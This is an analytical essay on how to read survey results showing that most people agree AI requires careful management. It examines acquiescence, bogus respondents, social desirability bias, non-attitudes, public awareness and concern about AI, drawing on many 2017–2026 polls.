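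The 65% may be slightly too low. Krosnick lists endorsing the status quo among the safe answers people give to save effort, and "about the right amount" endorses the status quo. In the experiments Kalton and Schuman review, offering a middle answer raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 49 points. "About the right amount" isn't quite a neutral answer, but some of the 26% may have picked it because it was easy to defend.

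The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down the answers to its question by what people expected AI to do to the United States over the next ten years. Optimists and pessimists answered it clearly differently, which was not the case for the careful-management question.

| Expected effect of AI | Respondents | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
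| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

People who expected very negative effects from AI were almost twice as likely to want more regulation as those who expected very positive ones. Concern therefore seems to explain part of the demand for regulation, or at least to go along with it. But 43% of those who expected very positive effects also said the government had done too little. That figure comes from only 84 people, and its margin of error is about 14 points after allowing for weighting. Even at the low end, more than a quarter of this group wanted more regulation, so some people want AI regulated without expecting it to do harm on balance.

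Agreeing out of habit can't explain the 65%, so it is better evidence of an opinion than 91% agreement with a one-sided statement. It is still vague, because Annenberg's question didn't name a rule or a trade-off, and respondents had to judge what the government had already done. A person may say "too little" because they have followed AI bills in Congress closely or because they have never heard of any AI regulation.

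### Careless and bogus answers

Some people rush through surveys to collect the reward, without trying to answer the questions. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who runs the centre's survey methods, calls them "bogus respondents". They tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", and news organisations have had to retract stories that relied on their answers.

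Bogus respondents are mainly a problem in opt-in surveys, which people can sign up for themselves. Kennedy calculates that somebody with five fake accounts could use AI to fill in enough opt-in surveys to earn $30,000 a month. Pew writes to randomly chosen home addresses, gives each person a single account and invites them to fewer than two surveys a month on average, so a cheat would earn about $22. Answers written by AI also may not lean the same way as human ones. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no", even when "no" meant agreement. Newer models may behave differently.

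Bogus respondents can distort measures of acquiescence. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, checked Hill and Roberts's data and found that the survey company had recorded 14 people's education as −3105, its code for "none of the above". When those 14 were excluded, people who claimed to have postgraduate degrees seemed the most prone to acquiescence. This contradicted decades of research, including the General Social Survey result that the least educated were the most affected by wording.

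Cruz and colleagues suspected that some of these respondents had lied about their degrees and weren't reading the questions. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original survey platform and 3,036 people on a better one. The average gap between the original and reversed statements was 11.7 points on the original platform but only 4.9 points on the better one, where education made no difference. So more than half of what looked like acquiescence on the original platform may have come from careless or dishonest respondents.

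Attention checks, questions that test whether people have read the text, only partly solved the problem. About 41% of respondents on the original platform passed all the checks, compared with 66% on the better one. Among those who passed on the original platform, the strange result for postgraduates was weaker but still present.

Bogus respondents can't be the main reason for agreement on careful management, because agreement was just as high in the Eurobarometer's home interviews and Quinnipiac's telephone poll, and nobody could sign up for either. Respondents who answer at random would lower agreement this high. If 10% of a sample chose at random between "agree" and "disagree", 91% agreement overall would mean that nearly 96% of the rest agreed.

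Random clicking would distort the results more for the small group who disagree. In the same example, five of the nine points of disagreement would come from people who hadn't read the statement, and only four from people who rejected it. A researcher who used this survey to study people who think AI needs no careful management would therefore mostly be studying people who answered without reading the statement. Kennedy similarly warns that opt-in polls can measure the opinion of all adults quite well but are unreliable about rare beliefs and behaviour.

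### Wanting to look responsible

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. Unlike acquiescence, it depends on what the statement says. An acquiescent person would agree with the reversed statement that AI does not require careful management, while a person who wanted to look responsible would disagree. Reversing the statement therefore can't detect social desirability bias, which pushes people towards the same opinion in both versions.

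Agreeing that AI needs careful management probably looks better than disagreeing, because most people like to be thought careful and someone who disagrees may sound reckless. For other questions about AI, the answer that looks better depends on the audience. An engineer at a software company might hide her worries so as not to seem ignorant, and an illustrator whose friends are losing work to AI might hide how much he enjoys using it. Social desirability could therefore push people across the whole public toward agreeing that AI needs careful management, while its effects on answers about hope and fear could partly cancel out.

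Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that respondents misreport their views to look better only if they have some person or group in mind, believe these people could find out their answer, think they prefer a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence for giving a different one. Telling an interviewer that AI doesn't need careful management risks a moment of awkwardness at most. Someone filling in an online form may have nobody to impress, though some people may still choose an answer that lets them think well of themselves.

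Reports of behaviour show that the bias can be large. Kalton and Schuman describe a small study in which researchers asked some people to promise to answer accurately, gave them detailed instructions and gave them feedback. In this group, 38% said they had read a newspaper's editorial page the day before, compared with 55% of people who had an ordinary interview. They also reported reading fewer books in the previous three months (2.9, compared with 5.3 in the ordinary interviews), and more of them admitted to watching television. The extra care may have improved people's memory as well as their honesty.

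Krosnick makes the same point about the best-known example, people who say they voted when they didn't. Attempts to make it easier to admit to not voting had failed to reduce these false claims, but warning people that they might be confusing one election with another did. He concluded that social desirability bias may be less common than researchers had assumed.

One way to detect social desirability bias is to assign people at random to an interviewer or an online form. If more people favour careful management when an interviewer is listening, some of them are probably trying to make a good impression or be polite. The 2017 and 2018 surveys allow only a rough comparison. In the European home interviews 7% disagreed, and in the American online survey 6% did. If people were ashamed to disagree in front of an interviewer, disagreement should have been rarer in the home interviews. The comparison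 shows no sign of a large bias, but the evidence is weak because other differences between Europeans and Americans may hide one.

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the pollster. One random half of the sample sees a short list of harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. The estimated share who agree with the sensitive statement is

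average number for the long list − average number for the short list.

Suppose people agree with an average of 1.6 statements on a list of three, and with 2.4 when the list also includes "AI is a technology that requires careful management". The difference of 0.8 means about 80% agree with the added statement. If 91% had agreed when asked directly, the pollster would estimate the bias at 11 points.

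The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. Someone who agrees with none of the harmless statements and also thinks that AI needs no careful management would have to report zero, which would reveal their opinion. The list should therefore include at least one harmless statement that nearly everyone accepts.

List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add their own variation. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of about one, a list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of almost nine points. A direct question with 91% agreement would have a margin of just over one point with the same sample size. Reducing the list experiment's margin to three points would take about 17,000 people.

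Blair, Coppock and Moor compared three decades of list experiments with answers to direct questions. They found that the bias in the direct answers was usually smaller than ten percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. Many researchers had chosen their subjects because they expected people to lie about them, so a bland statement about managing technology should produce less bias than most of those subjects did.

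There seems to be no published list experiment on the careful-management question or any other general statement about AI risk, and no published study that randomly assigned people to answer such a question either to an interviewer or on an online form. The size of the bias is therefore a guess. But if the wish to look responsible had added ten points to the 91%, and another 10% of people agreed with anything, sincere agreement would still be about 79%. Most people who say AI requires careful management very probably believe it, whether or not they know much about AI or worry about it.

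## Awareness: what respondents know and what they take AI to be

People can form an opinion on the spot because a pollster asks for one, and still hold it sincerely. Survey researchers call such an opinion a non-attitude. Non-attitudes are a problem for the awareness reading, because someone who first thinks about managing AI when asked can't be drawing on anything they had already learned about it.

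### Answers without opinions

Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that put the same political questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and ten in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. Suppose that a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin. The share who take the same side twice is then

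*s* + (1 − *s*)/2,

which equals 13 in 20 if *s* is 30%. On these assumptions, 70% of people had no real opinion on a typical question.

Converse used the third interview to test this idea. If the only people who switch sides are answering at random, anyone who switched between the first and second interviews should be equally likely to give either answer in the third. The answers to one question, about whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electric power, fitted this prediction almost perfectly. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion on this question. The answers to other questions fitted less well, and Converse thought this was because a small group had genuinely changed their minds.

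George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked Americans whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had invented. About a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). HuffPost's *Beware* reports that in one experiment, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24% to 4%. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues, reported in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986), and concluded that people answer largely because the interview pressures them to.

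YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 and offered "unsure" as an answer. Of 334 Americans, 9% wanted to repeal the act, 6% wanted to keep it and 85% were unsure. YouGov told another sample that President Obama wanted to repeal it, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. A third sample heard that Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, as did 4% of Republicans. In a British version that the journalist Jonathan Jones described in the *Spectator*, 18% gave an opinion, split evenly between repealing the act and keeping it.

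Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked British people about legislation that didn't exist. They concluded that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer in their own terms, so the answers don't seem to be random. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were slightly less likely to.

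Random answers would push any result towards an even split, so they can't explain why nine in ten people agree that AI requires careful management. But the experiment with Obama's name shows that a single hint can lead people who know nothing about a subject towards the same answer. The words "requires careful management" may be such a hint, since they sound sensible for any technology.

### Answers from whatever comes to mind

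In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a less bleak explanation of unstable answers. They argue that most people have reasons for both sides of most political issues. When asked a question, people remember only some of these reasons, especially ones they have thought about recently, and give the answer those reasons favour on average. Someone can therefore give opposite answers a month apart without changing their mind or answering at random.

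To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman interviewed 457 Americans in May 1987 about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and interviewed 360 of them again in June. One randomly chosen group answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed signs of being torn, such as giving reasons for both sides or remarking that the question was hard. The other group had to talk about both sides before answering, and about three quarters of them seemed torn. One teacher called for more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted to cut spending because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

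A question about careful management is different, because almost anything people remember about AI is a reason to agree. A film about a killer robot is one, but so is a report that AI can diagnose cancer, since doctors should be careful with a tool like that. Suppose that 85% of the thoughts people have about AI favour careful management, and that each respondent recalls three thoughts at random and goes with the majority. The share who agree is then

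0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94.

In this example 94% agree, although nobody had an opinion before the interview. If the pollster came back a few months later, 89% would give the same answer again, because nearly everyone agrees both times. Counting unchanged answers helped Converse find non-attitudes on divisive issues, but it would miss them here. To find them, the pollster would have to check whether people who disagreed the first time were more likely than others to disagree again, which they wouldn't be in this example.

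People may also have opinions that they can't easily put into words. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller writes that his earlier book on public opinion underrated such opinions. A respondent who can't explain why AI needs careful management may still have felt uneasy about AI for years.

### Empty minds or vague questions

The main objection to Converse is that people may have had stable opinions that his questions measured badly. Someone who mildly favours public housing might support it in one survey and oppose it two years later, because the question doesn't specify how much housing or who would pay for it. Achen (1975) estimated that such vagueness explained nearly all of the instability in Converse's data.

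Converse had already considered this objection. He looked at how people answered the standard question about an issue they had brought up themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers were much more stable, almost as stable as people's loyalty to a political party. Everyone was asked the same question, so its wording can't be the only reason that people who cared less about the issue gave less stable answers.

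Smith (1981) reviewed the debate in *Nonattitudes* and criticised both sides for drawing lines too sharply. He pointed out that Converse never made clear how empty an answer had to be to count as a non-attitude. Such an answer could come from someone who had no idea what the question meant, or from someone who fully understood it and formed a sincere view on the spot. The roofer who thinks any powerful tool needs careful handling would be in the second group.

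Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), separated the two explanations by combining several questions, which reduces the error from any one of them. In one survey, they compared 475 Americans' answers to four economic questions in 1972 and 1976. Among people who knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on all four issues, the correlation between the two years was 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. Among people who got all four wrong or didn't know, it was 0.36. If vague questions were the main cause of unstable answers, combining them should have made the second group's answers much more stable too. Across several surveys, Freeder and colleagues estimated that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

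Opinions about AI seem moderately stable, at least over a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in both the spring and the summer of 2026, and their answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation for how much they had heard about AI was only 0.56. Some people will have heard more between the interviews, but some of the instability probably comes from vague answer options, as Achen would have expected, because "a lot" and "a great deal" are hard to tell apart.

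### The same answer for AI and robots

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people think about AI when they answer the careful-management question. Agreement was practically the same whether the statement named AI, robots or both. GovAI reports that "don't know" answers were also similar, at 11% for AI, 10% for robots and 13% for both, and that taking them into account didn't change the result.

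The experiment can't prove that the technology named made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average answers runs from about 0.19 points lower for robots than for AI to 0.01 points higher. Even the largest gap in that range would be small on a scale from −2 to 2.

One explanation is that people thought of AI and robots as more or less the same thing, which would mean only that they had a blurred idea of the subject. Another is that they responded to "requires careful management" and paid little attention to which technology the statement named. In that case, their answers would reflect hardly any opinion about AI.

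Another experiment in the same survey counts somewhat against the first explanation. Zhang and Dafoe gave each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) without defining it, and asked which of ten applications used that technology. For nine of the ten, the share who ticked it depended on the term. Only social robots, which interact with people, got similar results for all four terms. People clearly didn't treat all four terms as interchangeable, though this comparison doesn't show exactly where they drew the line between AI and robotics.

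People can also know that AI and robots are different and sincerely believe that both need careful management. The experiment can't distinguish these people from those who ignored which technology was named, because both groups would give the same answers. Inattention to the technology named still seems likely to be part of the explanation, since people who tell technologies apart when they have to might not bother when the statement sounds right either way.

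### What people recognised as AI in 2018

The same task shows what Americans in 2018 thought AI was. All ten applications used AI or machine learning, but GovAI reports that people recognised it mainly in machines that talk or move by themselves. Of those who were asked about AI, 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, and 56% driverless cars. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging, or Netflix and Amazon recommendations.

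Some respondents may have known more than their answers suggest. Only 68% of the people asked about robotics ticked industrial robots, even though the term includes the word "robots". Respondents who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly tended to tick fewer applications, so carelessness was probably part of the reason. GovAI also mentions the "AI effect", people's tendency to stop calling something AI once it has become ordinary. For example, someone who used Google Translate every week may have thought of it as just a website.

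These results show that the 84% who agreed with the statement about AI in 2018 can't all have had the same technology in mind. Many of them probably wanted careful management of robots and driverless cars and hadn't thought about search engines. The results predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, so they don't show what people think of as AI today.

### What people know and picture in 2026

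By the summer of 2026, nearly all Americans had heard of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 23% said they had heard, read or seen "a great deal" about it, 20% "a lot", 34% "a moderate amount" and 19% "a little", and 5% said "nothing at all". Young people reported hearing more than older people, with 34% of those under 30 answering "a great deal", compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

Using AI is also common, though less so than hearing about it. Over the previous month, 16% had used it almost every day, 18% many times, 25% a few times and 20% once or twice, while 21% said they had never used it. These figures depend on what people count as AI. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that people often use AI without knowing it. Some of the 21% had presumably done so that month by searching the web or following a streaming service's recommendations.

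Surveys that let people talk freely show what this awareness consists of. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers between March 23 and April 3. When asked how they felt about AI, 33% gave answers that the firm classed as "concerned but mixed", the largest group. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and faked videos. This is fairly good evidence for the awareness reading, because people brought up regulation without a pollster suggesting that AI needed managing. But the firm doesn't say how many did.

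The recordings also show how general most people's knowledge was. The firm listed six AI companies and their products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most people had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Someone who can't do that may still know that AI is powerful and that experts argue about its risks, but they are unlikely to have a view on how companies should manage it.

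Answers also depended on what the firm had just told people. In one question, it explained that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and then asked about AI in war. Most comments were critical. In another question, it told people the military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and this time supporters were the largest group. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict such a change, because each question brought different reasons to mind.

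Some of these reasons come from films too. Yam said that a notable share of people who answered Pew in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which machines turn against humans. *2001* came out in 1968, so many respondents could have had an idea of dangerous AI long before they used any. This may help explain why agreement was already high when fewer than half of EU residents had recently heard anything about AI.

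For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined something futuristic they had never used.

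People also differed in whose benefits they considered. Of those who thought only about AI's effects on individuals, 62% said that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who thought at least partly about society, only 31% said that the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. Second Raven has an interest in this finding, because it promotes AI interviews as a better method than standard polls. People may also have made up reasons to fit the answers they had already given, which is a risk whenever researchers ask for explanations afterwards. Still, respondents probably didn't all picture the same thing when they heard "AI", because the term covers both chatbots and fitness trackers.

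These differences matter less for the careful-management question, since a person picturing ChatGPT and a person picturing an armed drone can both easily agree with the statement. Pollsters could reduce the confusion by telling respondents what they mean by "AI". Before asking whether people supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and gave five examples drawn at random from a list of 14.

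### Whether informed people agree more

The awareness reading predicts that people who know more about AI agree more often. Zhang and Dafoe's report breaks down agreement by wording and country but not by knowledge. The best available substitute is Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, which the centre breaks down by how often people use AI. Frequent users have also heard more about AI, as these figures from June and July 2026 show.

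| Use of AI in the past month | Respondents | Had heard at least a moderate amount | Expected a positive effect on the US | Said "too little" regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 253 | 53% | 9% | 71% |
| Once to a few times | 583 | 76% | 14% | 70% |
| Many times or almost every day | 483 | 91% | 29% | 63% |

Frequent users were eight points less likely to want more regulation than people who had never used AI. That gap could be chance, because its margin of error is about nine points, but there is no sign that more contact with AI raises the demand for rules. Frequent users are also more optimistic, which might offset any effect of knowledge. And people can use AI often without understanding it. A student who asks a chatbot for help every evening may know less about AI's risks than a retired judge who has never tried one but reads the newspaper.

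Knowledge and near-universal agreement don't always go together on other subjects either. Smith describes a Gallup poll from the 1970s in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time. Among people who called a balanced budget very important, 65% knew that the budget wasn't balanced, compared with 85% of those who thought balancing it was unimportant. Smith doubted that ignorance itself made the issue seem important, but many people strongly supported a sensible-sounding goal without knowing whether it had been met.

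### What "not sure" would change

Giving people an easy way to say they have no opinion should reduce the number of non-attitudes. Smith reports that an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 points. In 1978, the General Social Survey asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7% when interviewers didn't mention that answer and 22.4% when they did.

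Suppose that 91% of people agree that AI requires careful management, 4% disagree and 5% say unprompted that they don't know. If offering "not sure" added 20 points to the last group, drawn from the other two in proportion to their size, agreement would fall to 72% and disagreement to 3%. The share agreeing among people who gave an opinion would still be about 96%. Adding the option would therefore show how many people had no settled view, but it probably wouldn't uncover hidden opposition.

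Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the careful-management question, but surveys suggest a smaller effect. Zhang and Dafoe's online survey already offered "don't know" as an answer to that question, and only 12% chose it, a share that had fallen by 2023. About a quarter of the same sample chose it when asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, so people were willing to admit they didn't know. They may have felt less need to say so about careful management because agreeing requires so little knowledge.

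In the 2017 European survey, 11% of Portuguese respondents answered "don't know", the highest share in the EU, and only 4% disagreed. Most of the Portuguese who didn't agree therefore had no opinion. In Hungary, where agreement was only five points lower, most of the people who didn't agree rejected the statement.

Yam said that when Pew asked Americans whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third chose "not sure". That question is harder than the one about careful management, because people have to predict how AI will affect their own lives. But the result shows that many people who have heard of AI haven't decided what it means for them.

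## Concern: worry, perceived likelihood and priority

People can sincerely believe that AI requires careful management without being worried about it. Whether they count as concerned also depends on whether concern means feeling worried, thinking harm is likely, or treating the issue as a priority. Someone can be frightened of flying while knowing that a crash is very unlikely. A smoker may expect to fall ill but hardly think about it, and a parent may worry constantly about schools without ever basing a vote on them.

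To measure worry, pollsters ask how worried people are, or how much they worry from day to day. To measure perceived likelihood, they offer answers such as "likely" and "unlikely", or ask for a percentage. Both kinds of question can be about harm to society or to the respondent. To measure political priority, pollsters ask how urgent AI is, have people choose from a list of issues, or let them name the country's problems in their own words.

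If people agree on careful management because they are concerned, at least one of these measures should come close to nine in ten.

### Extinction and everyday worry in 2023

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. On June 2 and 3, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the statement, using answers from 2,407 adults on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They weren't a random sample, so Rethink Priorities estimated how answers varied with age, income, education, party and other characteristics, then used the population's known make-up to predict what all American adults would say.

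By this estimate, 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When Rethink Priorities also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. The choice of verb made little difference, though the same people answered both questions and may have wanted to be consistent.

Agreement with the CAIS statement was far lower than the 91% agreement with the careful-management statement in the United States and Europe earlier that year. Both statements are general and include no policy or tradeoff, but the CAIS statement names a particular disaster and compares it to nuclear war, which gives people something to reject.

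Many of those who agreed with the CAIS statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority were fairly calm. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 68% worried at most "only a little bit", 24% worried "a fair amount", and about 8% worried more. Even if the 41% of adults who did not agree with the statement were all among the 68%, at least 27% of adults must have agreed with it while worrying a little at most. That is nearly half of everyone who agreed.

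Publicity about the statement doesn't seem to have alarmed people much either. Rethink Priorities asked the same question about worry in April and June. A randomly chosen member of the public in June would be more worried than one in April 52% of the time, counting ties as half. If worry hadn't changed, the figure would be 50%.

Respondents also estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. The mean, median and most common answer can differ this much within one set of answers. For example, if five people answered 1%, 1%, 15%, 38% and 75%, their mean would be 26%, their median 15% and their most common answer 1%. A headline saying that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would exaggerate what most of them think.

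The median may be too high as well. In April, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction using worded answers and estimated that 66% of adults thought it "not at all likely". If two thirds of the public held that view, the median in June should have been close to zero. The two polls may not have covered the same period, but the format probably mattered, because a person who types 15 may just mean "unlikely". Rethink Priorities warned that people who give probabilities don't necessarily understand what those numbers imply.

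A 15% chance is slightly lower than the chance of rolling a six with one die. Anyone who really thought AI was this likely to kill everyone would have good reason to worry more than a little. Many respondents had probably never put a number on the danger until the pollster asked. Even those who believed their answer may not have worried much, because 2100 is far away and people can believe in a distant danger without dwelling on it.

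### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample to rate the statement and explain their answers, and 31.2% disagreed. Of these, 36% said that other problems mattered more, often mentioning climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% compared with 27.8%). Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said that humans would stay in control of AI (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%), thought it incapable of causing harm (5%) or dismissed the danger as science fiction (2.9%). Some people gave more than one reason.

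Some respondents who disagreed still wanted AI to be monitored. One saw no risk of extinction but thought that AI "should be carefully used and monitored", which is very close to the careful-management statement. Another saw no high risk to the human race at present but wanted AI development monitored. Both would presumably be among the nine in ten who agree on careful management, so that figure doesn't show that people fear extinction.

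Many other comments were about how AI ranks among dangers. A person can think that AI is a serious danger and nuclear war a worse one, and Rethink Priorities points out that people who objected to the comparison might still support action on AI. The low ranking wasn't new. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put AI near the bottom of 15 global risks for both likelihood and harm.

The researchers didn't analyse the comments of people who agreed, partly because many of them just repeated that AI was a risk. People who had agreed without much thought might write that, but so might worried people who had little more to say.

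### Worry and fear of extinction in 2026

By September 2026, 73% of Americans surveyed in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned that future AI systems could threaten even human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed public warnings about AI agents, systems that act on their own, going out of control.

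The words "could potentially" in this question make it easy to express concern. Someone who sees a 1% chance of AI causing a disaster could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are therefore better evidence of serious worry than the 73%.

The same people answered Quinnipiac's question about guardrails. Since 91% thought guardrails important and only 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 18% of Americans wanted guardrails without expressing that concern. In addition, 74% called guardrails very important and 38% were very concerned about survival, so at least 36% of Americans called guardrails very important without being very concerned. That is nearly half of the 74%.

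Some of them were surely concerned about something else. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A person who fears fraud or AI-designed weapons may want strong guardrails but think a machine uprising is absurd.

Worry is also fairly high when the questions are broader. Fox News reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. This is compatible with the calm that Rethink Priorities found in 2023, because a person may tell a pollster they are very worried about AI and still go weeks without thinking about it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 40% of respondents were more anxious than hopeful, 27% were more hopeful and 26% were equally anxious and hopeful.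 Women were much more likely to be anxious than hopeful (45% to 21%), while men were evenly split. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 58% were more anxious, compared with 26% of frequent users.

Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between May 29 and June 3, 2026, thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is a remarkable share, but less than a third of the share who agree that AI requires careful management.

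### Harm to society and harm to oneself

Concern also depends on who people expect AI to hurt. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asking how risky AI would be for society, the average American and the respondents themselves. The table gives the answers in percentages.

| How risky AI will be | For society | For the average American | For the respondent |
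|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.9 | 4.4 | 11.9 |
| Mostly not | 11.5 | 18.7 | 29.6 |
| Somewhat | 37.0 | 42.2 | 34.4 |
| Mostly | 28.7 | 21.0 | 13.9 |
| Very | 19.9 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Nearly half (48.6%) chose one of the two highest answers for society, about a third (34.7%) for the average American, and about a quarter (24.1%) for themselves. If "not at all" counts as 1 and "very" as 5, the average scores are 3.5, 3.2 and 2.8.

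The risk to society may reasonably be higher than the risk to oneself, since faked videos, for example, could damage elections without doing any one voter much harm. It is harder to explain why people thought the average American was in more danger than they were themselves. If the sample resembles the public, respondents' average risk should be about the same as the average American's. Psychologists have long known that people tend to think bad things are more likely to happen to others, which may partly explain this. But if AI seriously harmed a few people and no one else, most people would face less risk than the average.

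By contrast, about the same share of people expected AI to be highly beneficial to society (25.5%), the average American (22.7%) and themselves (25.3%), so they weren't simply playing down every effect AI might have on their own lives.

Worry about one's own job is also limited to a minority. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

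Worry about society still counts. A woman who lives on a hill may care a great deal about flood defences because her neighbours live in the valley. But someone who expects harm only to other people will probably think about it less often than someone who expects to lose their job. That would help explain why many people see risks but few worry every day.

In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 86% thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. That is close to the share who agree that AI needs careful management, so the concern reading can explain most of the agreement if "somewhat risky" counts as concern. But that is a very mild view. The roofer might call ladders somewhat risky and still climb them every day. On measures of stronger concern, the figures in these surveys range from about a quarter to just under two thirds.

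### Why AI's priority depends on the question

Results vary even more when pollsters ask about political priority, largely because AI has to compete with other issues more in some questions than in others. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reported a May survey in which 1,002 registered voters said how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, people rated how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. People did not have to choose between AI and the cost of living in either poll.

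Navigator Research made people choose by asking which five issues on a list the president and Congress should focus on. Voters in the poll that Jain described named their top two issues. Interviewers for Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series offer no list. They ask an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026), and Gallup sorts the answers into categories afterwards.

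| Source | Time of survey | Type of question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | May 2026 | How urgent AI regulation is | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Labow | September 2026 | How important aims within AI policy are | About 80% for keeping AI under human control |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Choose five issues | 21% |
| Jain | May to June 2026 | Name two issues | 6% |
| Gallup | September 2026 | Name the most important problem, without a list | 1% for computers and technology in general |

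Some of these differences are due to arithmetic. When everyone chooses five issues from a list of 20, the average issue is chosen by 25% of people. When everyone chooses two, the average falls to 10%, and when everyone chooses one, to 5%. A rating scale has no such limit, because respondents can rate every issue extremely urgent.

The AP-NORC question also concerned priorities within AI policy. Someone could think human control is the most important part of AI policy and still think AI policy matters much less than hospitals. The result shows what people want from the government when it deals with AI, but not how much time they want it to spend on AI.

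Comparing age groups also suggests that urgency and perceived risk are different. In the 2025 survey, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the two highest answers for risk to society, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. But in the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were less likely than voters aged 65 and over to call AI regulation urgent (69% vs. 84%). The comparison is rough because the polls covered slightly different groups at different times. Still, if perceived risk to society were the main reason people called regulation urgent, the younger group should have been more likely to do so.

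AI has become a higher priority over the past year. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator Research's respondents chose it as one of their five issues. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue the firm tested in 2026. By then about as many people chose AI as chose crime or taxes, though far more chose inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) or health care (41%).

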